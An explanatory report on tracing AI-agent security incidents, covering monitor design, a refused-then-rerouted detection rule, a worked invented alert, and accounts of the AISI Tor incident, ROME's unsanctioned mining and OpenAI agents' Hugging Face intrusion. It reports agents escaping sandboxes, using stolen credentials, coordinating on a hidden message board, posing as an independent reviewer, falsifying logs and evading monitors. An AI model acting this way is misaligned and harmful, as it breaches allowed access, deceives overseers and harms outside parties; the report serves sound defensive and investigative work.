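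The model behind an agent can also change. The new one may use different commands for the same task but still appear in the log as `docs-agent`. It may also respond differently when something blocks it. OpenAI reports that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit a sandbox restriction, while its long-running model often kept trying. A baseline from the earlier models would not have shown this behavior. Each record should therefore include the model's version so that the organization can build a new baseline after a replacement. Until that baseline exists, the organization has to rely on fixed rules and closer review.

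In a cybersecurity evaluation, the agent's task may be to find weaknesses in a practice machine, so searching for open ports and trying to gain access are normal. A detector for attack-like behaviour would raise alerts in every run, and the team would probably switch it off. Here, assigned work differs from an unauthorized attack in its target, so the evaluators can list the practice machines and the few other services the agent needs, and flag every connection to anything else.

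Such a rule can be much stricter in a test sandbox than in Dana's workspace. Dana and her agent may have good reasons to visit a new website every day, but a sealed sandbox has almost no harmless outgoing traffic. If only one harmless connection in 1,000,000 matches the rule, the base-rate problem largely disappears.

### Single actions, whole runs and groups of runs

Chetan Arora told The Indian Express that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss four kinds of behaviour: slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic, coordination between agents, an agent editing its own activity logs, and an agent using a permitted tool for an unintended purpose. Storing logs where the agent cannot change them, as described above, solves much of the log-editing problem. Detecting the other three depends heavily on how much activity the detector examines at once.

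Checking each action separately can allow the fastest response and needs the least data, but it can miss harmful combinations. Reading a customer list and uploading an archive may each be fine alone but a problem together. These checks can also miss misuse of a permitted tool, because each call looks legitimate until someone compares it with the task.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had paused internal access to a long-running model after incidents in which each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. It then built a monitor that reviews the whole run as it develops for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

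OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, but OpenAI gives neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. OpenAI judged every missed action to be low in severity. In one, the model explored other machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to log in to some that belonged to other employees. That may have done no damage, but an investigator would still want an alert.

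Arora also suggested a more specific rule to The Indian Express. He thought an alarm should have gone off when the OpenAI agent was refused and then tried a second route into the Australian government website. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* similarly describes a sudden rise in refused calls as a strong sign of prompt injection, but presents no measurements.

The rule needs some care, because agents constantly recover from errors. If a file is missing, looking in another folder is normal. The harness or gateway should therefore record why a request failed and separate policy refusals from missing files, timeouts and typing mistakes. A detector could then flag a run if

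1. an access control refuses a request,
2. the agent later seeks the same data or effect through another tool, address or account, and
3. nobody has approved the new route in between.

Step 2 may need a language model, since two routes to the same data can look very different in a log. The rule should apply for the rest of the run, because a five-minute window would miss the slow attempts on Arora's list. Nobody appears to have measured how many false alerts the rule produces, so an organization should first test it on old transcripts.

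Checking whole runs also changes the arithmetic. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless commands, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false alert in a run of 300 commands is

$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 26\%$$

If a single alert stops a run, about a quarter of these harmless runs will stop. Zhang and colleagues flag a run after one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones, which lets weak evidence accumulate. The three-verdict rule added eight correct detections and one false alarm in their test, but two correct detections and five false alarms on the validation set, so it may need adjusting for each kind of work.

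Even a perfect check on each run can miss coordination. Arora says that none of the roughly 700 agents involved in the Hugging Face breach looked suspicious individually. If 700 agents each contacted the same unfamiliar address once, a rule that requires five contacts by one run would produce no alerts, but counting runs per destination would give 700. Similar counts can reveal when unusually many runs use one credential or write to one shared folder. To avoid false alarms, the count has to account for the job, because 700 copies of one evaluation may all have been told to fetch the same package. Arora also notes that when the agents belong to different companies, neither company may be able to observe the whole exchange.

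### Blocking before execution or reviewing afterwards

Checking a command before it runs can prevent the damage, but the agent has to wait. If each check takes 4 seconds, the agent waits 20 minutes over a run of 300 commands. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the rules reduced the average number of checks per run from 8.15 to 2.33. The same proportional reduction would cut the wait to about 6 minutes.

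Token use falls more slowly than the number of checks, because the model may read a long trace each time. Checking every action used 47,800 tokens per run, while checking selected actions used 14,600. At 40,000 runs a day, that is about 1.9 billion tokens compared with 580 million. Reviewing finished runs avoids the delay and lets the organization schedule the work, but it can still be expensive. OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity covers 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to The Indian Express.

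Review afterwards can also use better evidence, because what happened at the end of a session can help interpret the beginning. Zavrak's detector works this way, but it classifies a session only once it is complete, and by then an agent may have uploaded a customer list. *TrajAD* (2026) describes an intermediate approach that checks a run periodically and halts it before the next step if something looks wrong. The approach also checks for endless loops and redundant actions. These waste resources but are usually not unauthorized, so they should go into a different queue from possible breaches.

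False alarms matter more when they interrupt work. The first detector in the calculation above would block about 1,000 harmless commands a day. Zhang and colleagues' design terminates an agent that meets the threshold, so an unnecessary termination nine hours into a run could waste all nine hours. OpenAI's pause wastes less work, but it leaves the decision to a user who wants the task finished and may continue without checking after repeated false alarms. OpenAI made its first version deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt less.

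METR, an AI safety research organization, recently described a monitor that checks each proposed action and passes suspicious ones to a human reviewer. According to The Indian Express, METR noted that this process can fail if an action never reaches the monitor, falls outside the monitor's criteria or evades detection, or if the reviewer wrongly clears it. To find out later which of these happened, an investigator needs a record of what the monitor received, its verdict and the reviewer's decision.

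It makes sense to block actions that break a clear rule, pause those that would be hard to reverse, and review the rest afterwards. Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber told ITPro that deletions, payments, changes to access rights and external communications should require human approval. The upload would count as an external communication. But if Dana saw only a request to run `./publish.sh`, she would probably approve it, because she had asked for the documentation to be published. The approval request would have to appear after `tar` had built the archive and before `curl` sent it, and it would have to list the files inside.

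## Tracing an alert back to a workspace

A network alert may contain little more than a time, an outgoing address and a destination. If 2,000 agents share that outgoing address, any of them could have triggered the alert. To find the right one, an investigator uses shared fields to join the alert to one record after another, as with the upload, until they reach a record that identifies the workspace. A mistake in any join leads to the wrong run, and can be hard to notice because that run also has a transcript full of plausible commands.

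### The order of work

1. Save whatever will soon disappear: the tables of open connections, the list of running processes, the container's memory and files, and any log that the system overwrites. Suspend the automatic deletion of sandboxes and logs.
2. Fix the time window, correcting for differences between clocks.
3. Follow the network address to a host, a container, a run and a workspace.
4. Find the process that opened the connection, and the tool call that started the process.
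5. Read the transcript before and after that call.
6. Search other runs for the same action.
7. Contain the incident by stopping runs, blocking destinations and cancelling credentials.

Containment comes last because the earlier steps identify what needs to be contained. But if the action is already harming someone, the organization should cut the connection before tracing it.

Step 3 usually begins with address translation. Many machines share one public address, so a router replaces each machine's inside address and port with the public address and a port it assigns. The router needs this mapping only while the connection is open. Unless it logs the mapping, the investigator can't trace the public address to a machine.

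| Join | Field | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Public address to inside address | Outgoing port and time | Nobody logged the translation, or the router reused the port |
| Proxy to the machine behind it | Client address and port in the proxy's log | Every request appears to come from the shared proxy, and its log has expired |
| Inside address to host | Address assignments at that time | A different machine has the address now |
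| Host to container | Container's address and port, then its identifier | Several containers used the same name or address |
| Container to run | Run identifier attached to the container | One container served several runs |
| Run to workspace and owner | Register of jobs | Someone deleted the entry when the job ended |
| Connection to process | Source port and process number | The host and the container number the same process differently |
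| Process to tool call | Parent process, start time, command text | The process started long after the call |

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a company is training a model to repair software. At 02:50 the engineer on call, Lena, opens this invented alert:

```
firewall alert
time         02:17:46
source       203.0.113.24, port 41207
destination  198.51.100.77, port 443
rule         destination not on the list for training jobs
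decision     allowed, alert raised
```

A scheduled job deletes finished sandboxes every hour, and its next run is in ten minutes, so Lena suspends the job and saves the connection tables. The heartbeats show that the firewall's clock is 6 seconds fast, while the other clocks agree to within a tenth of a second, so the connection opened at about 02:17:40.

```
address translation log
opened       closed       inside             outside
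02:17:40.1   02:17:43.0   10.4.7.19:38816    203.0.113.24:41207
02:17:45.8   02:18:20.3   10.4.7.22:51880    203.0.113.24:41207
```

The router used port 41207 twice within a few seconds. Without the clock correction, Lena would have picked the second line and investigated the wrong machine. Destinations in the log would also have identified the correct line.

The address register shows that a host called `node-31` held 10.4.7.19 that night. The host also translates addresses, because each of its containers has a private address.

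```
node-31 connection log
02:17:40.0   172.18.0.6:50122 leaves as 10.4.7.19:38816

node-31 container log
started    stopped    id     name       address      run
01:12:09   02:02:51   5b07   worker-6   172.18.0.6   r-8790
02:03:15   02:41:02   c9e1   worker-6   172.18.0.6   r-8812
02:41:30   running    77fa   worker-6   172.18.0.6   r-8835
```

Three containers used the same name and address, one after another. Only `c9e1` was running at 02:17:40, when the connection was made, so the run is `r-8812`. If Lena had queried `node-31` at 02:50 to find which run `worker-6` belongs to, she would have got `r-8835`, which started almost 24 minutes after the connection. The job register lists `r-8812` as one of 64 attempts to repair the same project in `job-912`, and includes the name of that job's owner.

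```
process records, container c9e1
time         process   parent   event
02:17:38.9   311       12       start     bash -c "python report.py"
02:17:39.0   312       311      start     python report.py
02:17:39.3   312       311      read      /work/env.txt
02:17:40.0   312       311      connect   198.51.100.77:443, from port 50122
```

Process 12 is the program that runs commands for the harness. The port, 50122, matches the one in the connection log. So far this looks like theft, because a script read the environment's settings, which include an access token for the company's package server, and contacted an unknown address. Lena cancels the token immediately, then reads the transcript.

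```
transcript, run r-8812
02:15:02.4   call_55   shell        cat CONTRIBUTING.md
             result    "... send test results and environment
                       details to results.example.org ..."
02:16:31.0   call_56   write_file   report.py
02:17:38.8   call_57   shell        python report.py
             result    exit code 0, "report accepted"
```

The project's guide asks human contributors to report their test results to the project's website, and the agent reported its own. The command was unauthorized because nobody at the company had asked for a report and training jobs may not contact that site. The remedy is to change the task and the network rule, and there is no intruder to look for. After `call_57`, the agent returned to the repair and finished it.

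Lena then searches the other 63 attempts. The file name `report.py` appears in four of them. The destination appears in eight, including four where the agents gave their scripts different names. She pauses `job-912`, blocks the destination, keeps the files of all nine sandboxes and asks the website's operator to delete the reports. She also checks the package server for any use of the token from an unfamiliar address since the first of the nine uploads.

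If the translation log had expired, Lena could have searched every host's process records for connections to 198.51.100.77 at 02:17:40. That would fail if the agents used a proxy, because the process records would list only the proxy's address. When one link between records is missing, investigators can check whether two records further apart in the chain share a field.

Lena could read 64 transcripts if she had to. Larger collections need a filter. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a set of 6,390 runs, from nine models making ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks, in which many transcripts exceed 10,000 words. If all of them were that long, someone who reads 250 words a minute would need

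$$\frac{6{,}390 \times 10{,}000}{250 \times 60} = 4{,}260 \text{ hours}$$

which is more than two years of full-time work. Language models can do much of this reading, but it is expensive and the results need checking. In its report on the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, METR (2026) estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 in API credits. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that the models doing the analysis were often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. He called the analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. It is therefore safer to ask a model to find the passages about a particular action than to ask it whether the agent did anything wrong.

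The search should include runs even if no monitor raised an alert for them. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that METR's researchers estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. The rest may still have left transcripts and network records.

### A Tor alert at the AI Security Institute

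The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes an alert on 28 July 2026. AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found that in one run the agent had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project on GitHub.

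Tor hides the sender from the recipient, but AISI was at the sender's end and could still use its own monitoring to identify which system the traffic came from. Network records there would not normally reveal the final destination of Tor traffic, so the transcript is more useful for finding it.

AISI declared an incident, ended all the runs and isolated the machines within one hour of the alert. Later that day, it disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI responded quickly once alerted, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. In the most serious run, it continued for more than a day. A diagram from AISI's technical report, described by Willison (2026), has a timeline of 34.5 hours. AISI acknowledges that it detected the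 traffic through general monitoring after the fact, and that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It also says that the agent's use of Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub triggered the alert. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access.

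The alert led back to one run. AISI then used automated scans and expert reading to review the transcripts of all 122 runs, which tested seven models on two simulated networks. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

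Nine of 43 is 21%, but this is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within its scope. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for using its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

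Because of those shared accounts, an account name does not reliably identify the run that took an action. *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026) reports that an agent exposed its GitHub access token in a public post, where agents in separate runs picked it up. An investigator who started from the GitHub account name would reach the run that created the account, even if a different run had taken the action. The time of the action and the matching tool call are more reliable. The paper's review covered more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per run, so finding that tool call requires precise times.

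After someone warned that the code was malicious, the agent also edited its earlier public activity on GitHub to make it look harmless. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that analysed the incident for corporate lawyers, concludes that independent records became important for this reason. An investigator should save a copy of any public page that the agent can still edit, and compare it with the transcript.

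AISI's analysis so far is mixed, and it cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. Pignati reads the record more confidently, and quotes a summary in which the agent reasons that GitHub is probably "genuinely real". AISI's caution seems better founded because, as Lowenstein Sandler notes, the provider gave it only summaries of the model's reasoning, which may be less faithful than the original. The harness also used a model to condense earlier parts of long runs. According to Pignati, this could turn a suspicion that someone was real into a flat statement that they belonged to the simulation. A harness should therefore keep the original messages even after it stops sending them to the model.

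AISI also cannot say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts or outside testing. It reports no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

### Firewall alerts from ROME's training servers

AISI's alert was easy to connect with an evaluation already under way. A team at Alibaba had a harder time because it first suspected the wrong cause. The team was training ROME, a model for agents that write software and use a terminal. *Let It Flow* (2025), its technical report, recounts that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

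The team first treated this as a conventional security incident, such as a mistake in the outgoing traffic rules or an outside intrusion. That was reasonable, since organizations that work with agents also face ordinary attackers. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes how thieves stole one of METR's API keys in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credits. But faulty rules couldn't have been the whole explanation, because even if they let traffic out, some program still had to send it.

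The violations recurred across multiple runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with system telemetry and the records of the reinforcement learning runs. The unusual traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent called tools and executed code. In the model's logs for those episodes, the team found that the agent had started the tool calls and code that led to the traffic. The task prompts did not include instructions to do this, and the tasks did not require it. In one case, the agent had opened a connection that could give an outside machine remote access to a cloud server. In others, it had used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

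Matching times would have been weak evidence without the logs. Suppose a server hosts 50 sandboxes and each spends 10% of its time executing code. At a randomly chosen moment, the chance that at least one of them is doing so is

$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%$$

so an intruder's traffic would nearly always coincide with some agent's tool call. ROME's training software can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, which would make chance matches across the whole system practically certain. The match becomes convincing when the same episodes keep coinciding with alerts and the code in them accounts for the traffic. The recurrence helped for this reason, since each new alert was another chance to rule out a coincidence.

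*Let It Flow* doesn't report the number of violations or affected runs, or how long the tracing took. The prompts contained no request for mining or remote access, but the files and packages in the tasks might have, and the paper doesn't describe searching them. The logs are good evidence that the agent's tool calls caused the traffic, but weaker evidence that the behaviour arose spontaneously from training, as the team believes.

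Central logging probably saved a lot of work. ROME's sandbox manager gives each task its own sandbox and network policy, and collects the logs in one place. The separate policies could also shorten future traces if the firewall recorded which policy a connection violated. An alert would then identify one sandbox, and the team would not have to wait for a pattern to emerge.

### When to stop a run

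Both Lena and the ROME team were investigating activity that had already happened. If the agent is still working when the investigator finds it, someone has to decide whether to let it continue.

The strongest reason to stop at once is to prevent harm to people outside the organization, who never agreed to take part. The organization can't undo what happens on their computers. In AISI's worst case, the agent responded to a public warning about its code by denying the accusation and using a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. Earlier, a member of the public had tested the code inside an isolated container, which the agent could briefly access. An agent that can cancel records, spend money or pass on credentials can make the damage worse with every command.

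Letting a run continue can show an investigator what the agent is trying to achieve, which other accounts it uses and whether other agents are involved. The false reviewer is some of the most informative evidence in AISI's case, and it exists because nobody had stopped the run. AISI hadn't chosen to let the run continue, because it didn't know about it yet. Deliberately leaving the agent online to collect such evidence would have been very hard to defend to the project's maintainer.

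The ROME case also offers some support for waiting to see whether alerts recur, since the team might have blamed a faulty firewall rule if they had occurred only once. Repeating the task in a sandbox with no network connection is a safer way to get a second observation. However, the agent may behave differently the second time, as OpenAI's long-running model sometimes did in replays. It may also give up or try something else when its connections fail.

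It makes sense to continue observing only if

- everything the agent can affect is inside a disposable environment,
- its records go to a store that it cannot change,
- someone is watching who can stop it immediately, and
- there is a deadline for ending the observation.

An agent that keeps searching for forbidden files in a sealed test sandbox could meet these conditions. Lena's run would not have met them even if she had caught it in progress, because it had sent a working token to an outside site. If the investigator can't tell whether the conditions hold, the run should stop.

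Investigators can usually stop a run without destroying evidence by using the container software to freeze every process. This preserves the processes' memory and gives investigators time to copy it along with the files. Pausing only the harness stops further requests to the model, but programs the agent has already started will keep running. Deleting the sandbox is worse because it removes files the investigators need and leaves in place any accounts, messages and scheduled tasks the agent created elsewhere. After every run had ended, AISI still had to work with GitHub to remove what its agent had left there.

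## How the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion was traced to OpenAI's agents

The evidence in the Hugging Face case was split between two companies, whereas in the AISI case one organization ran the agents, received the alert and held the transcripts. Hugging Face had found an intruder in its systems but didn't know who it was, and OpenAI had transcripts of the agents responsible but hadn't yet discovered what they had done. The companies connected their investigations on 20 July 2026, nine days after agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers.

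The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a given weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string. Some of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Many of the agents that got stuck looked for another way to pass. Most of the agents involved were instances of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a few were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

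### The message board and the shared credential

The sandboxes for this test had no direct connection to the internet. Agents installed software from copies stored on a package server inside OpenAI's network. By design, many workloads shared a credential for this server. On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't find a file it needed, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. The shared credential let them do this without exploiting a vulnerability, so the individual requests may have looked like ordinary use.

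This message board made attribution harder because its credential, like the shared `docs-upload` account, couldn't by itself identify the run that left a note. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads after an outage in early July. Within days, agents rebuilt the board using requests that required no login, so investigators no longer had even a shared account to start from.

Agents signed many of their messages with names they chose themselves. The agent that started the main July board called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task joined under a similar name and took over much of the work. Such a signature is a useful search term but weak evidence of identity, because another agent could have copied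 it.

The board also let one run act on what another had found or decided. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. A request made with one of these would carry the name of the person whose credential had leaked. As with the GitHub token in the AISI case, the run that used a credential could not be assumed to be the one that found it.

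Instructions spread in the same way. Wijk and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments that led back to one coordinating agent. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An investigator needs transcripts from both agents' runs to explain that command.

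### Three alerts

On 27 June, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about a port sweep, a series of connection attempts that reveals which services on a network respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognized that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. However, the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports this decision. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice, but one possible reason is that a port sweep can look like assigned work in a test of hacking ability.

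The agents had already done much more than the alert suggested. The previous evening, they had obtained administrator rights on the package server and created two administrator accounts. OpenAI doesn't mention anyone checking the server's accounts in response to the alert. Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might have prevented the agents from running their own code on the server, which they first did on 29 June.

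Another team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board in late May, along with instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say whether the on-call staff knew about this. If they had known, they could have realized that the problem was at least a month old and had also appeared outside this evaluation.

Heavy use by the agents made the package server unavailable late on 4 July, and an alert followed on 5 July. This time, responders found an unauthorized user account, unauthorized storage areas, altered settings and plug-ins that could run commands. They correctly concluded that the server was compromised at the administrator level. They took it offline, saved a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, and later started using a rebuilt server. The cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

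OpenAI says the leaders responsible for this response were not aware of the board or of the significance of the agents' communication. By then, the team that noticed the activity in late May and the responders of 27 June had both seen the board. Their information would have changed the problem the leaders had to solve, because rebuilding a server can remove a stolen administrator account but doesn't change agents that have already learned to look for a channel like the board. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first board existed.

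The rebuild also erased the board from the working server. OpenAI's later timeline gives times to the minute for several messages from before the rebuild, so at least some records survived, perhaps in the saved copy. Without such a copy, repairing the server could have destroyed the evidence of how the agents cooperated.

Another warning came on 6 July, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. An attempt succeeded 35 hours later. The rule described earlier, which flags a refusal followed by another route to the same effect, might have caught this. It would have needed to cover all the runs together, because one agent may have been refused and another may have found the new route.

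The third alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, was for unusual requests to manage identities and permissions, made through the package server's roles. Responders connected the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also gained full control of one of the machines the package server ran on.

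At first, nothing connected this alert with Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents' actions against its infrastructure were not part of the chain that led to the Hugging Face compromise, and its report describes no internal alert on 11–13 July, the days of the main break-in. The investigation therefore began with a different set of actions by related agents. If those agents had not acted against OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its part in the attack.

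Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day to ask, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against* (Willison, 2026) lists this enquiry under 16 July. The third alert was still two days away, and OpenAI had no apparent reason to ask whether the intruder was one of its own agents.

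### The match on 20 July

OpenAI's responders found that the agents had been keeping files in an account on an outside storage platform, which OpenAI does not name. The files saved from this account included Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July so that it could invalidate and replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so for two of them in response to its own incident. It added that its investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account.

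| Link | What it supports | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Two credentials already rotated | Both companies were dealing with the same stolen credentials | Two intruders had the same credentials, or Hugging Face had replaced them as a precaution |
| Name of OpenAI's package server | The activity involved OpenAI's infrastructure | Ordinary traffic from a customer, or a name that someone else copied |
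| Same outside storage account | Both sets of actions used one store for their files | Someone else used the account's leaked credentials |

The strength of the first link depends on which credentials they were. Hugging Face said in its 16 July disclosure that it had replaced the affected credentials and started a broader precautionary rotation, so an already rotated credential might be one that it had no evidence of anyone stealing. OpenAI's report says that Hugging Face had detected an attacker taking these credentials, which makes the link stronger. It would be stronger still if they came from inside Hugging Face's production systems, because anyone could have found the user credentials exposed on the internet. OpenAI doesn't say which kind they were. It concluded from this link only that it was "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident.

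The server name points more directly to OpenAI, but OpenAI doesn't say where it appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. It might only have shown that a customer was using the service if it was in a log of ordinary downloads, but it would be much harder to explain innocently if it was in the intruder's own files or commands.

The outside account is probably the best of the three links, because OpenAI found it by following its agents' activity and Hugging Face found it separately while tracing the intruder. The account name alone would have been weaker evidence, since the agents had found the account's credentials in a public archive of leaked text, where someone else could have found them too.

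The three links support one another. If another intruder had been responsible, they would have needed to take the same credentials and use the same storage account, and OpenAI's server name would still have needed a separate explanation. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents' activity was "likely related" to the compromise, and disclosed its involvement the next day. That confidence was reasonable given that the links tied the attack to OpenAI's infrastructure, but the company still needed transcripts to find out which agents had done what.

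### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes what the company knew before the intrusion was traced to OpenAI's agents. A language model sorted the company's security records and helped flag a group of related signals. Other models then analysed a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. They reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. The company could tell that the attacker was an automated system of agents, but it didn't know which model powered them.

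Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with models from commercial providers, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. An organization that plans to use a model for incident investigations should therefore test beforehand whether the model will process real attack commands.

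Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face recovered these actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox the agent had used, so much of the reconstruction relies on the attacker's own records. Without those logs, Hugging Face would probably have known far less about the preparation because, according to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents spent only about two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure.

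The daily totals come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*:

| Date | Reconstructed actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox, setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers and network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
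| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access, cleaning up |

The first two days account for 4,914 actions, 28% of the total, all from before the main break-in. OpenAI dates the first agent command on a Hugging Face server to 16:07 on 11 July, the busiest day in this table. That agreement supports the match, although it would be much stronger evidence if the times of many individual commands matched to the minute.

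The total number of actions is a poor measure of damage because most of them failed, according to Hugging Face's findings as reported by Fortune (2026). The total also includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so it would omit any that an agent took through another machine without leaving a trace in the recovered logs.

### The review by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI also let outside researchers examine its transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but they used OpenAI's models for free in the analysis.

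OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the team read came from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the training incidents in May, the compromise of OpenAI's systems after 13 July, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, so it didn't check how OpenAI handled any of the three alerts. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but the public account of the responders' decisions comes mainly from OpenAI.

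The first set of transcripts covered about 285 runs that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. These transcripts could show how agents attacked, but not what share of the agents on the board took part, because the search could miss agents that declined. For the third visit, OpenAI instead searched for contact with the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts. After removing the overlap, the team had about 1,300 transcripts in total.

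With the larger set, Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so this rate applies only to the small minority that found the board.

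To check how complete the larger set was, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that wrote each one. They estimate that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contain only a little over 90% of it. Most transcripts lacked small pieces, partly because containers had been reset, and an unknown share ended too early. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the team reconstructed approximate times and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

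Their record of the board was also imperfect. OpenAI copied the server's storage on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access, so agents could have changed or deleted messages before the copy was made. Wijk and colleagues consider this unlikely because they never saw an agent succeed in deleting a message, but they had no transcripts from 19 July. Some agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. The team found false tool-call entries in about 7% of transcripts, all apparently small tests. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use.

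OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some figures. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where their report notes otherwise, none of the removed material was important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that they made some editorial decisions partly out of concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their findings. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, but the team read transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted.

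The team had to use GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, even though it was one of the two models in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have. It did make ordinary mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for one of the charts.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but don't know what it was. OpenAI's timeline doesn't mention it. If a scheduled job or an unrelated failure stopped the agents, the attack declined largely by luck.

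### What each party could see

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's first account as the victim's view and says that OpenAI identified the attacker. The outside review later added details about how the agents worked together.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Security records and recovered logs from the agent's sandbox | Transcripts, server storage, security alerts and files from the outside account | About 1,300 transcripts and the messages from one board |
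| Best evidence about | Which of its systems the intruder reached | Which models and evaluations were involved | How agents cooperated and what reasons they gave |
| Main limit | Could not identify the model from the records it first had | Depended on Hugging Face to confirm the match | Worked from data that OpenAI selected and supplied |

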